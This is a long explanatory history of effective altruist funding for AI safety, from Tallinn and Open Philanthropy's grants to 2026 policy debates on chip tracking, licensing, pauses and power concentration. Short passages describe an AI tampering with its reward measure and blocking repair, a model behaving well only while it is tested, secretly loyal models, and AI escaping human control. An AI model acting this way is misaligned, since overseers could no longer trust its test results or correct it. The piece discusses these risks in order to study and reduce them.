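Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of the calling service Skype, was one of the first rich people to take up the cause. In Effective Altruism's *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat* (2018), a conference interview, he credits Yudkowsky's blog posts about recursive self-improvement with persuading him. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965: an AI system able to improve its own design would then be better at improving it again. An accident in a laboratory could therefore produce a system that nobody could turn off. Tallinn says he checks arguments for bugs, as he would computer code, and gives the conclusion some probability if he can't find any.

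Fortune (2020) instead traces Tallinn's concern, and Elon Musk's, to their early investments in the London AI company DeepMind. Tallinn's own account is more specific. It also fits the dates better, since his interviewer remembers hearing him speak at a Singularity Summit, a conference about advanced AI, in 2010, the year DeepMind started.

Tallinn gave small sums to people he thought capable, then more if they stayed and produced something. By 2018 he had supported between 10 and 20 organisations and projects. He also co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Future of Life Institute near Boston, according to a profile by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The philosopher Huw Price, another founder of CSER, had heard the arguments many times but took them seriously only when someone like Tallinn, known for practical work in software,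 did so. In 2017 Tallinn decided to give faster, partly because he thought the human economy might not survive human-level AI, which would make any money he had saved worthless.

Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in January 2015, just after AI researchers had signed an open letter calling for work on safety. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, adding that he agreed with them and was therefore funding the research (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). CSER, which Musk also advised, expected most of the money to go to technical work and the rest to economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER, 2015).

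The institute planned to award about $6 million in its first round. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* records a further $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy, and Fortune (2015) reported that by July, 37 research groups were sharing about $7 million, an average of less than $200,000 each. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced a much larger award of £1 million for CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to study policy as well as technical questions. Musk was therefore funding some of the same people as effective altruists were, but he said his reason was that experts were worried, and he didn't claim to have compared AI with causes such as malaria.

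Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna started by comparing causes. Cha (2014), in *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz*, describes how Tuna, then a newspaper reporter, took charge of giving away most of a fortune that Forbes put at $8.1 billion. Friends told her to choose a cause she cared about, but she thought this would waste opportunities. She names Peter Singer's book *The Life You Can Save* as the catalyst for the couple's approach. In 2011 she began a list of possible causes that grew to hundreds of entries. She and Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell judged each by its importance, tractability and neglectedness.

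The couple considered funding work on asteroids early on but dropped the idea because NASA already tracks the big ones. By late 2014 AI was on their list of catastrophic risks, but preparing for pandemics looked like a more promising investment. They had made 61 grants worth nearly $45 million in three years and had not yet announced their main causes.

Moskovitz invested in an AI company, Vicarious, in 2012, but he dismissed the danger of AI as "sci-fi", as he recalls in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety* (2025). He assumed that developers would keep a dangerous system off the internet and switch it off if something went wrong, but then he watched them connect AI to the internet straight away. He also doubted that language models would ever do mathematics, even when OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. He changed his mind when he reviewed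 his predictions and found them wrong.

If his memory is right, his foundation made AI a priority about three years before he stopped doubting where the technology was going. The decision came more from Karnofsky and his staff than from the donor, because their method let them follow an argument he found strange.

### Why Open Philanthropy chose AI

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began as a joint project of GiveWell and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. Karnofsky, who ran it, had also been a sceptic. He wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that in 2007 he first came across the idea that an AI system might pursue the wrong goals. It bothered him that hardly anyone with relevant expertise seemed worried, and he guessed that the experts had good reasons they hadn't written down. As he got to know AI researchers, he decided that there were no such experts,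 because the problem mixed technical and social questions and did not belong to any academic field.

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Karnofsky set out how soon he thought the problem might become urgent. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Systems would probably qualify if they could do most of the world's full-time jobs at about the cost of employing people, or all the work of scientists in developing a technology that transformed the world.

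Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. His 10% is the chance that the technology arrives, whereas Ord's 10% is the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Karnofsky thought a catastrophic accident unlikely overall, because people would take precautions. If, for illustration, one case of transformative AI in ten ended in catastrophe, his figure would imply a risk of about 1% over the 20 years.

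Surveys of experts gave Karnofsky some support. In the one he found most useful, the typical researcher saw a 10% chance that by 2024 AI could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. But he thought most respondents had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with three researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. They and three others listed the unsolved problems in AI. The list did not look very long, and it seemed possible that one to three advances as general as deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress, would be enough. Together, the group's views suggested a probability of 10% or more.

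Karnofsky had previously criticised arguments for AI safety that resembled Pascal's mugging. He thought this case was different because 10% is large enough to compare with other forecasts, such as the 5% or lower chance he gave to meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years. He had also looked for evidence that could lower the figure and found none. This answers the charge of gambling on a tiny probability, but outsiders can check little of his evidence, because most of it was private conversation among friends. He said he could not expect the post to convince many readers.

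The case for spending money came in a second post. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, went through the three-part test:

- **Importance.** Dictators or terrorists could misuse transformative AI, or a system could do great damage while pursuing a badly specified goal. Karnofsky thought the stakes were so much higher than in US policy, another of his causes, that they outweighed a 90% chance that none of it would matter within 20 years.
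- **Neglectedness.** Many companies and universities worked on AI, but only a few organisations worked on its dangers. Most of these had links to effective altruism and little contact with mainstream AI research. Musk, the one other large donor Karnofsky knew of, was now putting his time and money into OpenAI.
- **Tractability.** This had long been his biggest reservation, since work on a technology that might be a century away could easily be wasted. He came round because the technology might also be less than 20 years away, and because his advisers had found problems that researchers could study already.

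One such problem concerns systems that learn by trying to maximise a reward, such as the score in a video game. A capable enough system might discover that it could tamper with whatever measures the reward, and then try to stop anyone from repairing the damage. It might look safe in every test because it had not yet had a chance to tamper. Researchers could try to design a system that pursued the goal its designers intended rather than the measured reward.

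Before committing itself, Open Philanthropy asked to speak with 35 AI researchers, looking particularly for sceptics, and spoke to 25. Most had not thought much about the risks but seemed broadly supportive. A few prominent researchers who were probably sceptical declined to talk, which weakens this evidence of support.

Karnofsky also listed reasons the decision might be wrong. His advisers and the effective altruism community might be an echo chamber. AI companies might deal with the dangers themselves, making his grants unnecessary, or catastrophic accidents might turn out to be easy to prevent. Publicity could lead to alarming press coverage and then premature regulation, which he thought would probably do more harm than good in 2016. He went ahead because Open Philanthropy practised "hits-based giving", which accepts many failed grants as long as a few succeed on a very large scale.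 Open Philanthropy later specified that his forecast runs until 2036.

### Thirty million dollars for OpenAI

OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory whose backers had committed $1 billion to it in 2015. It asked Open Philanthropy to fund safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed something bigger. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI could spend the money as it liked, and Open Philanthropy received no shares. Karnofsky joined the board and, with one other director, oversaw work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for more alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

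The grant was more than five times as large as Open Philanthropy's previous largest grant for AI risk, and its main purpose was to gain influence. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI came early, the laboratories that built it would matter far more than institutes that only studied the danger. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two best placed to build it. A seat inside one of them might improve that laboratory's decisions, make safety research more respectable and create jobs for people who wanted to do it.

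Open Philanthropy also disclosed unusually close ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had consulted its technical advisers about the grant. Disclosing the conflict of interest did not remove it. Amodei had helped to persuade Karnofsky that transformative AI might come soon, and that belief led Open Philanthropy to fund the laboratory where Amodei now worked.

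Critics within the movement have since asked whether the grant helped start the AI race it was meant to make safer. It funded a laboratory that was advancing AI, and the partnership may have reassured safety-minded researchers about working there. In *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor quotes Karnofsky's later defence that the board seat let Open Philanthropy help with governance at a crucial early stage. Karnofsky acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has made the world worse.

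The same contributor is unimpressed by OpenAI's 2023 promise to reserve 20% of its computing power for safety research. The computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, so a fifth of the 2023 total would be a tiny part of what OpenAI had by 2027.

Moskovitz told Stratechery that he too doesn't feel "super resolved on" the tension between supporting safety and supporting more capable AI. He said researchers who worried about the release of GPT-2 saw it as the "starting gun" for a race between laboratories. GPT-2 came out in February 2019, while Open Philanthropy was still funding OpenAI and Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board.

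The charge is hard to sustain if we consider only the money. The $30 million grant was 3% of what OpenAI's backers had committed, and OpenAI would very probably have existed without it. The grant may have been a larger share of what OpenAI actually spent, since pledges often arrive late or not at all. But Open Philanthropy justified the grant by the influence it would bring, and judging that influence requires knowing what OpenAI would have done with someone else in Karnofsky's board seat. Outsiders can't observe that, and the best evidence would be the board's private discussions.

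### How to build a field

Most of Open Philanthropy's other AI grants paid for field-building. The reasoning was that nobody in 2016 could know which research would matter 20 years later, but people who had spent those years thinking about the problem would be useful in many possible futures. Even a failed research project may train a specialist. One grant pays for a professor, who can then take on students, and the next pays for an institute where the students can work. With respected institutes in the field, ambitious people can enter it without damaging their careers, and officials who want advice know whom to ask.

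In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI grants, made a further argument for the strategy. He admitted that growing the field might be the wrong thing to do, but said he could at least measure its growth. The danger is that a funder will count researchers because it can't measure how many disasters it has averted, even though a field can grow quickly while working on the wrong problems.

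Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, the oldest of the university institutes, at Oxford in 2005, and the university closed it in 2024. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, led a group there that studied how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. The group became the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, in 2018 and left Oxford in 2021 as an independent non-profit.

Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million in 2016 to help launch the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in Berkeley under Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher. This was its largest grant for AI risk at the time, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. The next year it promised $3.75 million over three years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence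 Research Institute — General Support* (2017) lists Nick Beckstead, who later co-wrote the paper on tiny probabilities, as the grant's investigator.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) was a much bigger project, aimed at Washington. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* confirms a first grant of $55 million over five years, in January 2019. Open Philanthropy thought American security officials cared too much about staying ahead in technology and too little about accidents and arms races. It wanted them to have better advice before the demand for action grew. It also worried that a think tank on AI and security might draw attention to the subject and lead to harmful regulation.

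CSET took a grant from effective altruists without being an effective altruist organisation itself. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, and Open Philanthropy believed he broadly shared its interest in doing good cost-effectively. The founding team also included a former CIA China analyst, a former military appeals judge and a former Pentagon cyber official. Of the eight people Open Philanthropy described, only Helen Toner had worked for it. She had advised it on AI policy, then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as a GovAI affiliate, and she joined OpenAI's board in 2021. Few people knew the subject, so the same people held roles at the funder, the institutes and OpenAI.

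| Open Philanthropy grant | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's research programme | August 2015 | $1.2 million |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 2016 | $5.5 million |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | October 2017 | $3.75 million |
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.9 million |

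These grants add up to about $142 million, and CSET and OpenAI received 93% of it. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records the two later grants to CSET. Georgetown's figures are close, as CSET counted more than $100 million in total funding for 2019 to 2025. By August 2021 the center had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports.

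The institutes also needed recruits. 80,000 Hours published a guide to careers in AI policy in 2017, written by Miles Brundage, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. It pointed readers towards research institutes, AI companies and government, where the movement had few people. When the question of how audience members could help with AI safety came up in Tallinn's 2018 interview, he recommended following 80,000 Hours' advice because its staff had thought about it more than he had.

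The donors themselves saw the drawbacks of relying on so few funders. Open Philanthropy was reluctant to provide too much of any organisation's budget, since the organisation might then answer mainly to its funder and lose the benefit of other people's criticism. It was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's budget, but admitted that it was less comfortable with its share of its other AI grantees' budgets. Tallinn had the same difficulty with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports such institutes, and wanted other donors to join him. A field risks becoming the echo chamber Karnofsky had worried about when its main funder chooses the institutes, pays most of their bills and then asks them for advice.

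### The size of the field in 2021

By the end of 2021 the field had a presence at several leading universities and an institute in Washington, but it was still small. Greaves and MacAskill put annual spending by its only major foundation at under $30 million. The Future of Life Institute had suddenly become rich on paper after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency. Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* lists the institute's 2021 endowment as $665.8 million, but little of that money had yet reached researchers.

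Companies had been spending far more on AI for years. Google paid $500 million for DeepMind in 2014, more than three times the total of the grants in the table. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, the last full year of Open Philanthropy's grant. In 2021 investors put tens of billions of dollars into companies building and selling AI, something like a thousand times what the field's main foundation spent on making it safe.

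## From 2018: what effective altruist groups want governments to do

In 2018 the institutes that effective altruist donors had funded could list several ways AI might cause a catastrophe but had few policies to offer. In 2023 an employee of the movement's main funder published twelve proposals. Most would help a government find out who is building frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), check how dangerous it is, and stop it in an emergency. Effective altruists still disagree about pausing AI development, publishing models openly and competing with China. Many now also want more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power.

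### From research questions to policies

*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) set out a research agenda for GovAI, the Oxford group Dafoe directed. In its 2018 annual report, GovAI thanked Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and others for funding it. Dafoe concentrated on extreme risks partly because he was writing for people who already gave them priority, including many effective altruists. He didn't claim that these risks were likely or that they were the most important ones.

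To show what governments should prepare for, Dafoe imagined a leading AI company that expects a big push to give it superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, in fields such as cyber operations, persuasion or AI research itself. He described four ways for advanced AI to end in catastrophe:

- Leaders could use lie detection, surveillance and autonomous weapons to build a totalitarian state that citizens could not overthrow.
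- A great power could start a war to stop a rival from getting ahead, or a crisis could escalate faster than people could manage it.
- Developers could build superhuman systems whose goals conflict with human values. The result could be loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop them.
- Competition could force countries and companies to sacrifice what they care about in order to keep up with their rivals.

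Racing makes loss of control more likely, because safety research takes time that a developer in a race can't spare. A company that skimps on safety also keeps the profit, while other people, including foreigners and future generations, bear most of the risk. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, a standard reason for governments to intervene. Dafoe thought the right institutions could greatly reduce all four risks. But his agenda consists mainly of questions, and he deliberately gave no strong advice about which to tackle first.

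Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote around 2021 that it was hard to know which policies would clearly help. By April 2023, after rapid advances in AI, so many people were asking him for policy ideas that he published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. He said the opinions were his own, not those of Open Philanthropy or Anthropic, where he was an unpaid board member without shares. He warned that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny and that any of them might do more harm than good. Muehlhauser thinks the United States generally regulates too much, but he made an exception for AI because half the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

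The list is more than three years old, but it still covers much of what Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, pays for. In its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving asked for work on computing power, model testing, security, incident reporting, liability and international agreements.

### Tracking chips

Computing power is probably the easiest part of AI development to regulate. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, which officials can count, unlike ideas. Muehlhauser proposed that the government track every chip above a certain capability and require a licence from anyone who assembles a large cluster of them. Without tracking, a developer with undeclared chips could escape all the other rules.

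He also wanted security features on the chips themselves. These could show whether the owner was obeying the rules, limit how many chips work together, or shut the chips down remotely in an emergency. Because a cyberattack could disable remote shutdown, he suggested that large clusters also have a power switch with no network connection. As far as he knew, most data centres don't have one, and the lack of a switch worsened a fire that destroyed a data centre in Strasbourg.

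These measures are mainly a defence against loss of control and against dangerous projects that the government doesn't know about. The main objection is that they involve too much surveillance. When Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023) brought the list to a wider audience, it drew the complaint that monitoring hardware would create a surveillance society for computers and drive development underground. Muehlhauser's threshold partly answers this, because he meant it for the most advanced chips, which ordinary computers don't contain. But training methods become more efficient every year, so developers need fewer chips to reach the same capability. A regulator would eventually have to track ordinary hardware too or miss some dangerous projects.

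Export controls use the same bottleneck against foreign developers. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Muehlhauser left these controls off his list because they already existed and he saw both advantages and drawbacks. He stressed that they help keep the world dependent on one supply chain, so any safety feature later added to chips would reach almost everyone. The drawback is that a country cut off from foreign chips has a strong reason to build its own supply chain, and the controls then lose their force.

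In *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, offered $2 million to $10 million for work on such features. It hopes they could both enforce export controls and verify compliance with international agreements. The same technology could therefore help the United States hold China back or reach a deal with it.

### Rules for developers

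A registration rule requires developers to tell the government what they are building, and a licensing rule also lets the government refuse permission. Muehlhauser wanted licences for frontier models because they would give officials early warning of dangerous projects and more control over how far the models spread.

Opponents of licensing expect regulators to be too cautious, because officials are blamed for approving something that ends in disaster, while hardly anyone notices when they block a useful medicine or power station. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this worry is badly out of proportion. She considers the harm from regulating AI too much tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little, and expects most badly designed rules just to slow AI down. Her argument is strong if the risk of catastrophe is anywhere near 10%. It is weaker against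 rules that could increase the danger. Muehlhauser gives the example of government funding for safety research, which may improve AI's capabilities faster than the methods for controlling them if the government doesn't specify carefully what it wants.

Licences are of little use unless officials can tell which models are dangerous. Muehlhauser would require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and have an independent auditor do some of the testing. The tests might check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, so they address misuse as well as loss of control. Coefficient Giving has also sought work on "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to add certain safeguards or stop if a model shows a particular ability. The main objection is that tests can't rule out danger, because a capable model might recognise that it is being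 tested and behave well until it is released.

Testing and licensing also achieve little if someone steals the model. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, can run it without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. Muehlhauser would require strict cyber, physical and personnel security to keep dangerous models from spreading. But tight security makes it harder for outside researchers to study a model and find its faults.

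He also wanted developers to report certain accidents and near misses, as airlines do. A regulator could keep many reports confidential while it looked for patterns. The weakness is that companies would largely decide what to notice and report, so employees willing to speak up become more important.

Legal protection for whistleblowers has become more relevant as effective altruists worry more about abuse of power, though it isn't among Muehlhauser's twelve ideas. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, points out that officials can object to an order, resign or go public, and that this check may disappear if AI agents replace them. Longview was interested in systems that would let AI agents in government report illegal requests. Any such system could also leak secrets that a government has good reason to keep.

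Clear liability would make developers pay for physical or financial harm their models cause, including harm from careless security. Companies would then have a reason to invest in safety before anything goes wrong, and the government wouldn't have to decide which precautions are best. But liability works worst for the disasters effective altruists fear most, because a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody could sue it after human extinction.

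### Open or closed models

Some companies publish their models' weights so that anyone can run and modify them. Muehlhauser proposed controlling the export, to any country, of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, such as the amount $1 billion could buy in 2023. Posting weights online makes them available in every country, so the rule would in practice end open release of models above that threshold. He also proposed some restrictions on paid access to closed models, because customers can use a large model's answers to train a smaller one to perform about as well.

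The argument for keeping weights closed is that nobody can recall them after publication. If a closed model turns out to be good at designing viruses, its developer can withdraw it the same day, but the developer of an open model cannot stop people from misusing copies they have already downloaded.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope took the other side in a 2023 debate among effective altruists and others concerned about AI. He saw the concentration of power in the hands of dictators or corporations as the greatest danger, so he favoured rules that help small developers catch up and opposed rules that restrict AI to a few supposedly safer companies. Longview shares some of this worry, since it lists exclusive access to the best models as one way a small group could take control. But its proposals focus on oversight of governments and companies, and it does not ask for open release.

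Better technical safeguards could narrow the disagreement. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company outside the movement, publishes its own models' weights. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers credits worth up to $50,000 and suggests, among other ideas, training models in skills that help defenders of computer systems more than attackers. If this works, publishing a model would carry less risk, though a determined user could still retrain it. Until then, people who worry most about engineered pandemics have good reason to prefer closed models, while those more worried about tyranny can reasonably distrust the companies that would control them.

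### China and international agreements

Rules in one country do little if developers elsewhere can ignore them. Muehlhauser thought global regulation was necessary, but in 2023 he hadn't seen a proposal for a new treaty or institution that looked both feasible and effective. He guessed that the United States should first adopt a good policy at home and then persuade other influential countries to join, as it had done with chip controls.

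Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals that closed in October 2026, sought work on what countries such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands can do about transformative AI. Astralis planned to spend about $10 million on this work in collaboration with the funder Macroscopic Ventures. Some of these countries have leverage because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. Others could act as neutral inspectors of an agreement between the United States and China. Astralis notes that the European Union's AI Act already contains the first binding rules aimed at frontier AI companies.

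The main objection to a treaty is that a country could cheat. A country that stops while its rival continues in secret could lose its lead before it discovers the deception. Inspectors and chips that report their own use would reduce this risk, but the two governments would have to trust the inspectors and the chips, and trust between them is low. When American AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

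Effective altruists and their funders also disagree about whether democracies should try to stay ahead of authoritarian rivals in AI. Longview thinks they should. One of its twelve priorities is to build more computing power in allied democracies, so that no single country holds most of it and authoritarian rivals stay well behind. Muehlhauser weakly supported American subsidies for chip manufacturing and AI research in 2022, but a year later he leaned slightly towards thinking they would do more harm than good, partly because they could bring dangerous AI sooner.

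A lead over China makes the world safer only if the leading country uses some of it for safety. If American companies are racing one another just as hard, a two-year lead over China may never turn into extra time for testing. The case for racing therefore depends on a believable plan to slow down later, and nobody has yet shown that a leading government or company would carry one out.

### Pause or keep building

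Most people in this debate think AI could kill everyone, yet they disagree about whether to stop building it. The organisers of the 2023 debate couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, even though many participants had signed an open letter asking for one. One objection is that companies might need six months to prepare their next models anyway. Another is that chips would keep improving meanwhile, so AI could advance in one sudden jump when the pause ended. The companies that cared most about safety would also be the most likely to obey, which would let the others catch up.

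The blogger Scott Alexander would most like a global pause in AI development, hopefully lasting decades. Until about 2023, he recalls in *Against SURA* (2026), people in AI safety thought this had little chance. Their fallback was for the most careful companies to get ahead and then use their lead for alignment research, releasing a superintelligent system just before a less careful rival could. After ChatGPT alarmed the public, a global pause looked more achievable. Alexander supports working for one but thinks many people now neglect the fallback. He particularly objects to the view that careful companies have a duty to stop even if their rivals don't, because they might give up their lead and get nothing in return.

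Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could pause on a trial basis by halting its most advanced training runs, moving the staff to alignment and products, and starting again if nobody followed. A pause inside one company is also easier to organise, because the company can define it in terms of its own teams and projects. Irving leads Resolution, a new alignment organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, so he has a stake in how much safety research gets done.

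The risk of Irving's plan depends on the size of the company's lead. Two of Alexander's examples are leads of six months and two months. A two-month trial pause would use up a third of the longer lead and all of the shorter one, unless the researchers learned enough during the pause to make up for the lost time. The trial is therefore a reasonable risk for a company well ahead of its rivals, but a poor one in a close race unless the company has good reason to think they will pause too.

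Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the cost-benefit analysis of government spending on catastrophes, has argued that pausing would do more good later, when AI is closer to being dangerous. He worried that pausing voluntarily too early could use up the willingness to pause when it mattered, and he viewed a binding agreement among the great powers more favourably.

Some supporters of a pause have given up on effective altruism. Holly Elmore, who has organised protests for the campaign group PauseAI, complains in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that effective altruists stayed away from the protests and then dismissed the idea of a pause because the protests were small. "PauseAI is not an EA org", she writes. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement is too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI.

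But opinion within the movement is still shifting. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how its author came to support PauseAI's approach after taking part in the group's lobbying and protest. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI companies, including his own, to slow down. People who call for a slowdown are no longer at odds with the whole industry, though that doesn't mean they and the industry agree on how to achieve one.

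### What AI safety leaders think

The best recent evidence of what the movement's leading figures believe about AI comes from a survey of people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only event run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. The organisers surveyed them in February 2026, and 59 agreed to have their answers published.

The median respondent saw a 25% chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. The mean was 34%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The median respondent also saw an even chance that, by 2033, AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

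Even the lowest answer is 50 times the 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe that Greaves and MacAskill assumed in 2021. The comparison is loose, because the survey question covered all causes of catastrophe and included outcomes in which people survive without control. One respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10%. But people who hold such views don't think they are acting on a tiny probability, and their case for spending on AI safety depends much less on counting future generations.

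The survey also asked where the field should put more effort. Of the 59 respondents, 43 (73%) wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover. Opinion leaned slightly towards putting less effort into the risk that AI systems themselves take over, mainly because of respondents who expected powerful AI after 2032. Respondents could also choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, and they most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14.

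The respondents may still think technical research is important. The question was about additional resources, and technical research already gets a lot of money. Respondents may also have interpreted the question differently, some dividing a fixed budget and others assuming the whole field would grow.

One critic objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared an outlook, which the critic guessed accounts for about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The organisers had also recommended memos by prominent people who argued for giving human takeover more priority, and then polled attendees on that subject. An organiser accepted that the agenda and some of the popular memos had emphasised human takeover, but thought that many attendees had answered the poll before reading the memos. Attendees also soon replaced the organisers in choosing which memos to highlight,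 by voting on them.

The reading list could explain part of the enthusiasm for work on human takeover, but is less likely to explain the high estimates of risk, since most of these people had worked on the subject for years. The choice of guests could affect both results, because people who think the risk is small rarely become leaders in AI safety. The survey is good evidence of what one influential group believes, but not of how large the risk is.

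### Preventing people from seizing power

Dafoe listed totalitarianism as a danger in 2018, but funders now treat it as a problem in its own right. Longview explains how AI could make a takeover easier. Someone who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers, officials and judges to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI does most of their work, fewer people can refuse. An insider at an AI company could also train a model to be secretly loyal to one person, and governments and businesses might then adopt it without knowing about that loyalty.

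One possible defence is to build AI systems that refuse to break the law. But it's unclear whether a system should obey an order that looks lawful if it expects a court to strike the order down later. Tyrants can also change the law. Longview's other ideas include logging how companies train their models, keeping records of what AI agents do inside governments, and avoiding a single chain of command over large numbers of autonomous weapons.

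In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill makes a broader case that the movement should also work on coups, threats to democracy, AI-driven persuasion and the welfare of AI systems. He argues that these areas are neglected. Many fellowships now train people for technical safety research, and he estimates that a new researcher can earn around $1 million a year at some companies, including shares, but hardly anyone prepares people to work on preventing coups. He admits that these areas have few organisations for newcomers to join, and compares them to work on AI takeover in about 2014.

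Measures to prevent loss of control of AI can make a human takeover easier. Licences, chip tracking and remote shutdown would all give a government more power over AI. If the government is trustworthy, this makes everyone safer, but a would-be dictator could use the same powers to shut down rivals. Longview has asked for ways to regulate AI without concentrating power. It also warns that governments could misuse even its own proposed checks on models to control how companies train them. Supporters of the older measures now have to explain who would oversee the regulator.

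The calls for proposals that funders ran in 2026 cover both kinds of danger, along with the effects of AI on poor countries.

| Funder | Subject of the call | Money on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | AI governance, including law, company policy and technical methods | Usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for a first grant |
| Longview Philanthropy | Preventing extreme concentration of power | Typically $100,000 to $2 million a year for each grant |
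| Astralis Foundation | What middle powers can do about AI | About $10 million in total |
| Coefficient Giving | Health and wellbeing as AI transforms the economy | $10 million to $30 million in total |

ASU's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) says the health programme funds research and policy on how advances in AI will affect people, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, rather than new AI tools. Coefficient Giving also invited proposals on preventing engineered pandemics, because AI could make biological weapons easier to build (*Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*). Jaan Tallinn's priorities are more restrictive. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, they include certificates for data centres, speed limits, committees with a veto, and off-switches.

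Applicants for these grants do not have to be effective altruists. Coefficient Giving says it expects many strong applicants to disagree with most of its AI staff. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes only the funder's founders and many of its early employees as sympathetic to the movement.

Open calls account for a small part of the spending. After its governance call closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving moved staff time from that call to looking for gaps itself. In August alone, it committed $352 million to AI safety, security and field-building. Its largest AI safety grant so far, the $160 million for Resolution, pays for technical research. It has hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, and is offering to fund people who start new safety organisations. Its *Project Tailwind* compares what AI needs to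 the accident investigators, drug regulators and independent auditors that other industries already have.

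## From 2015: which scientists agree, and how many

Many AI researchers agree that AI could cause a catastrophe. In a 2023 survey of nearly 2,800 of them, the median respondent saw about a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. But more of them were worried about deepfakes, and some of the best-known scientists in the field think the danger of catastrophe is imaginary.

### The 2015 letter and the 2023 statement

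In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute invited leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico for a long weekend with economists, lawyers and people from the small AI safety field. Jaan Tallinn helped pay for it, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The organisers admitted no journalists. DeepMind's three founders and Stuart Russell sat on the organising committee. Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Yudkowsky on the panel.

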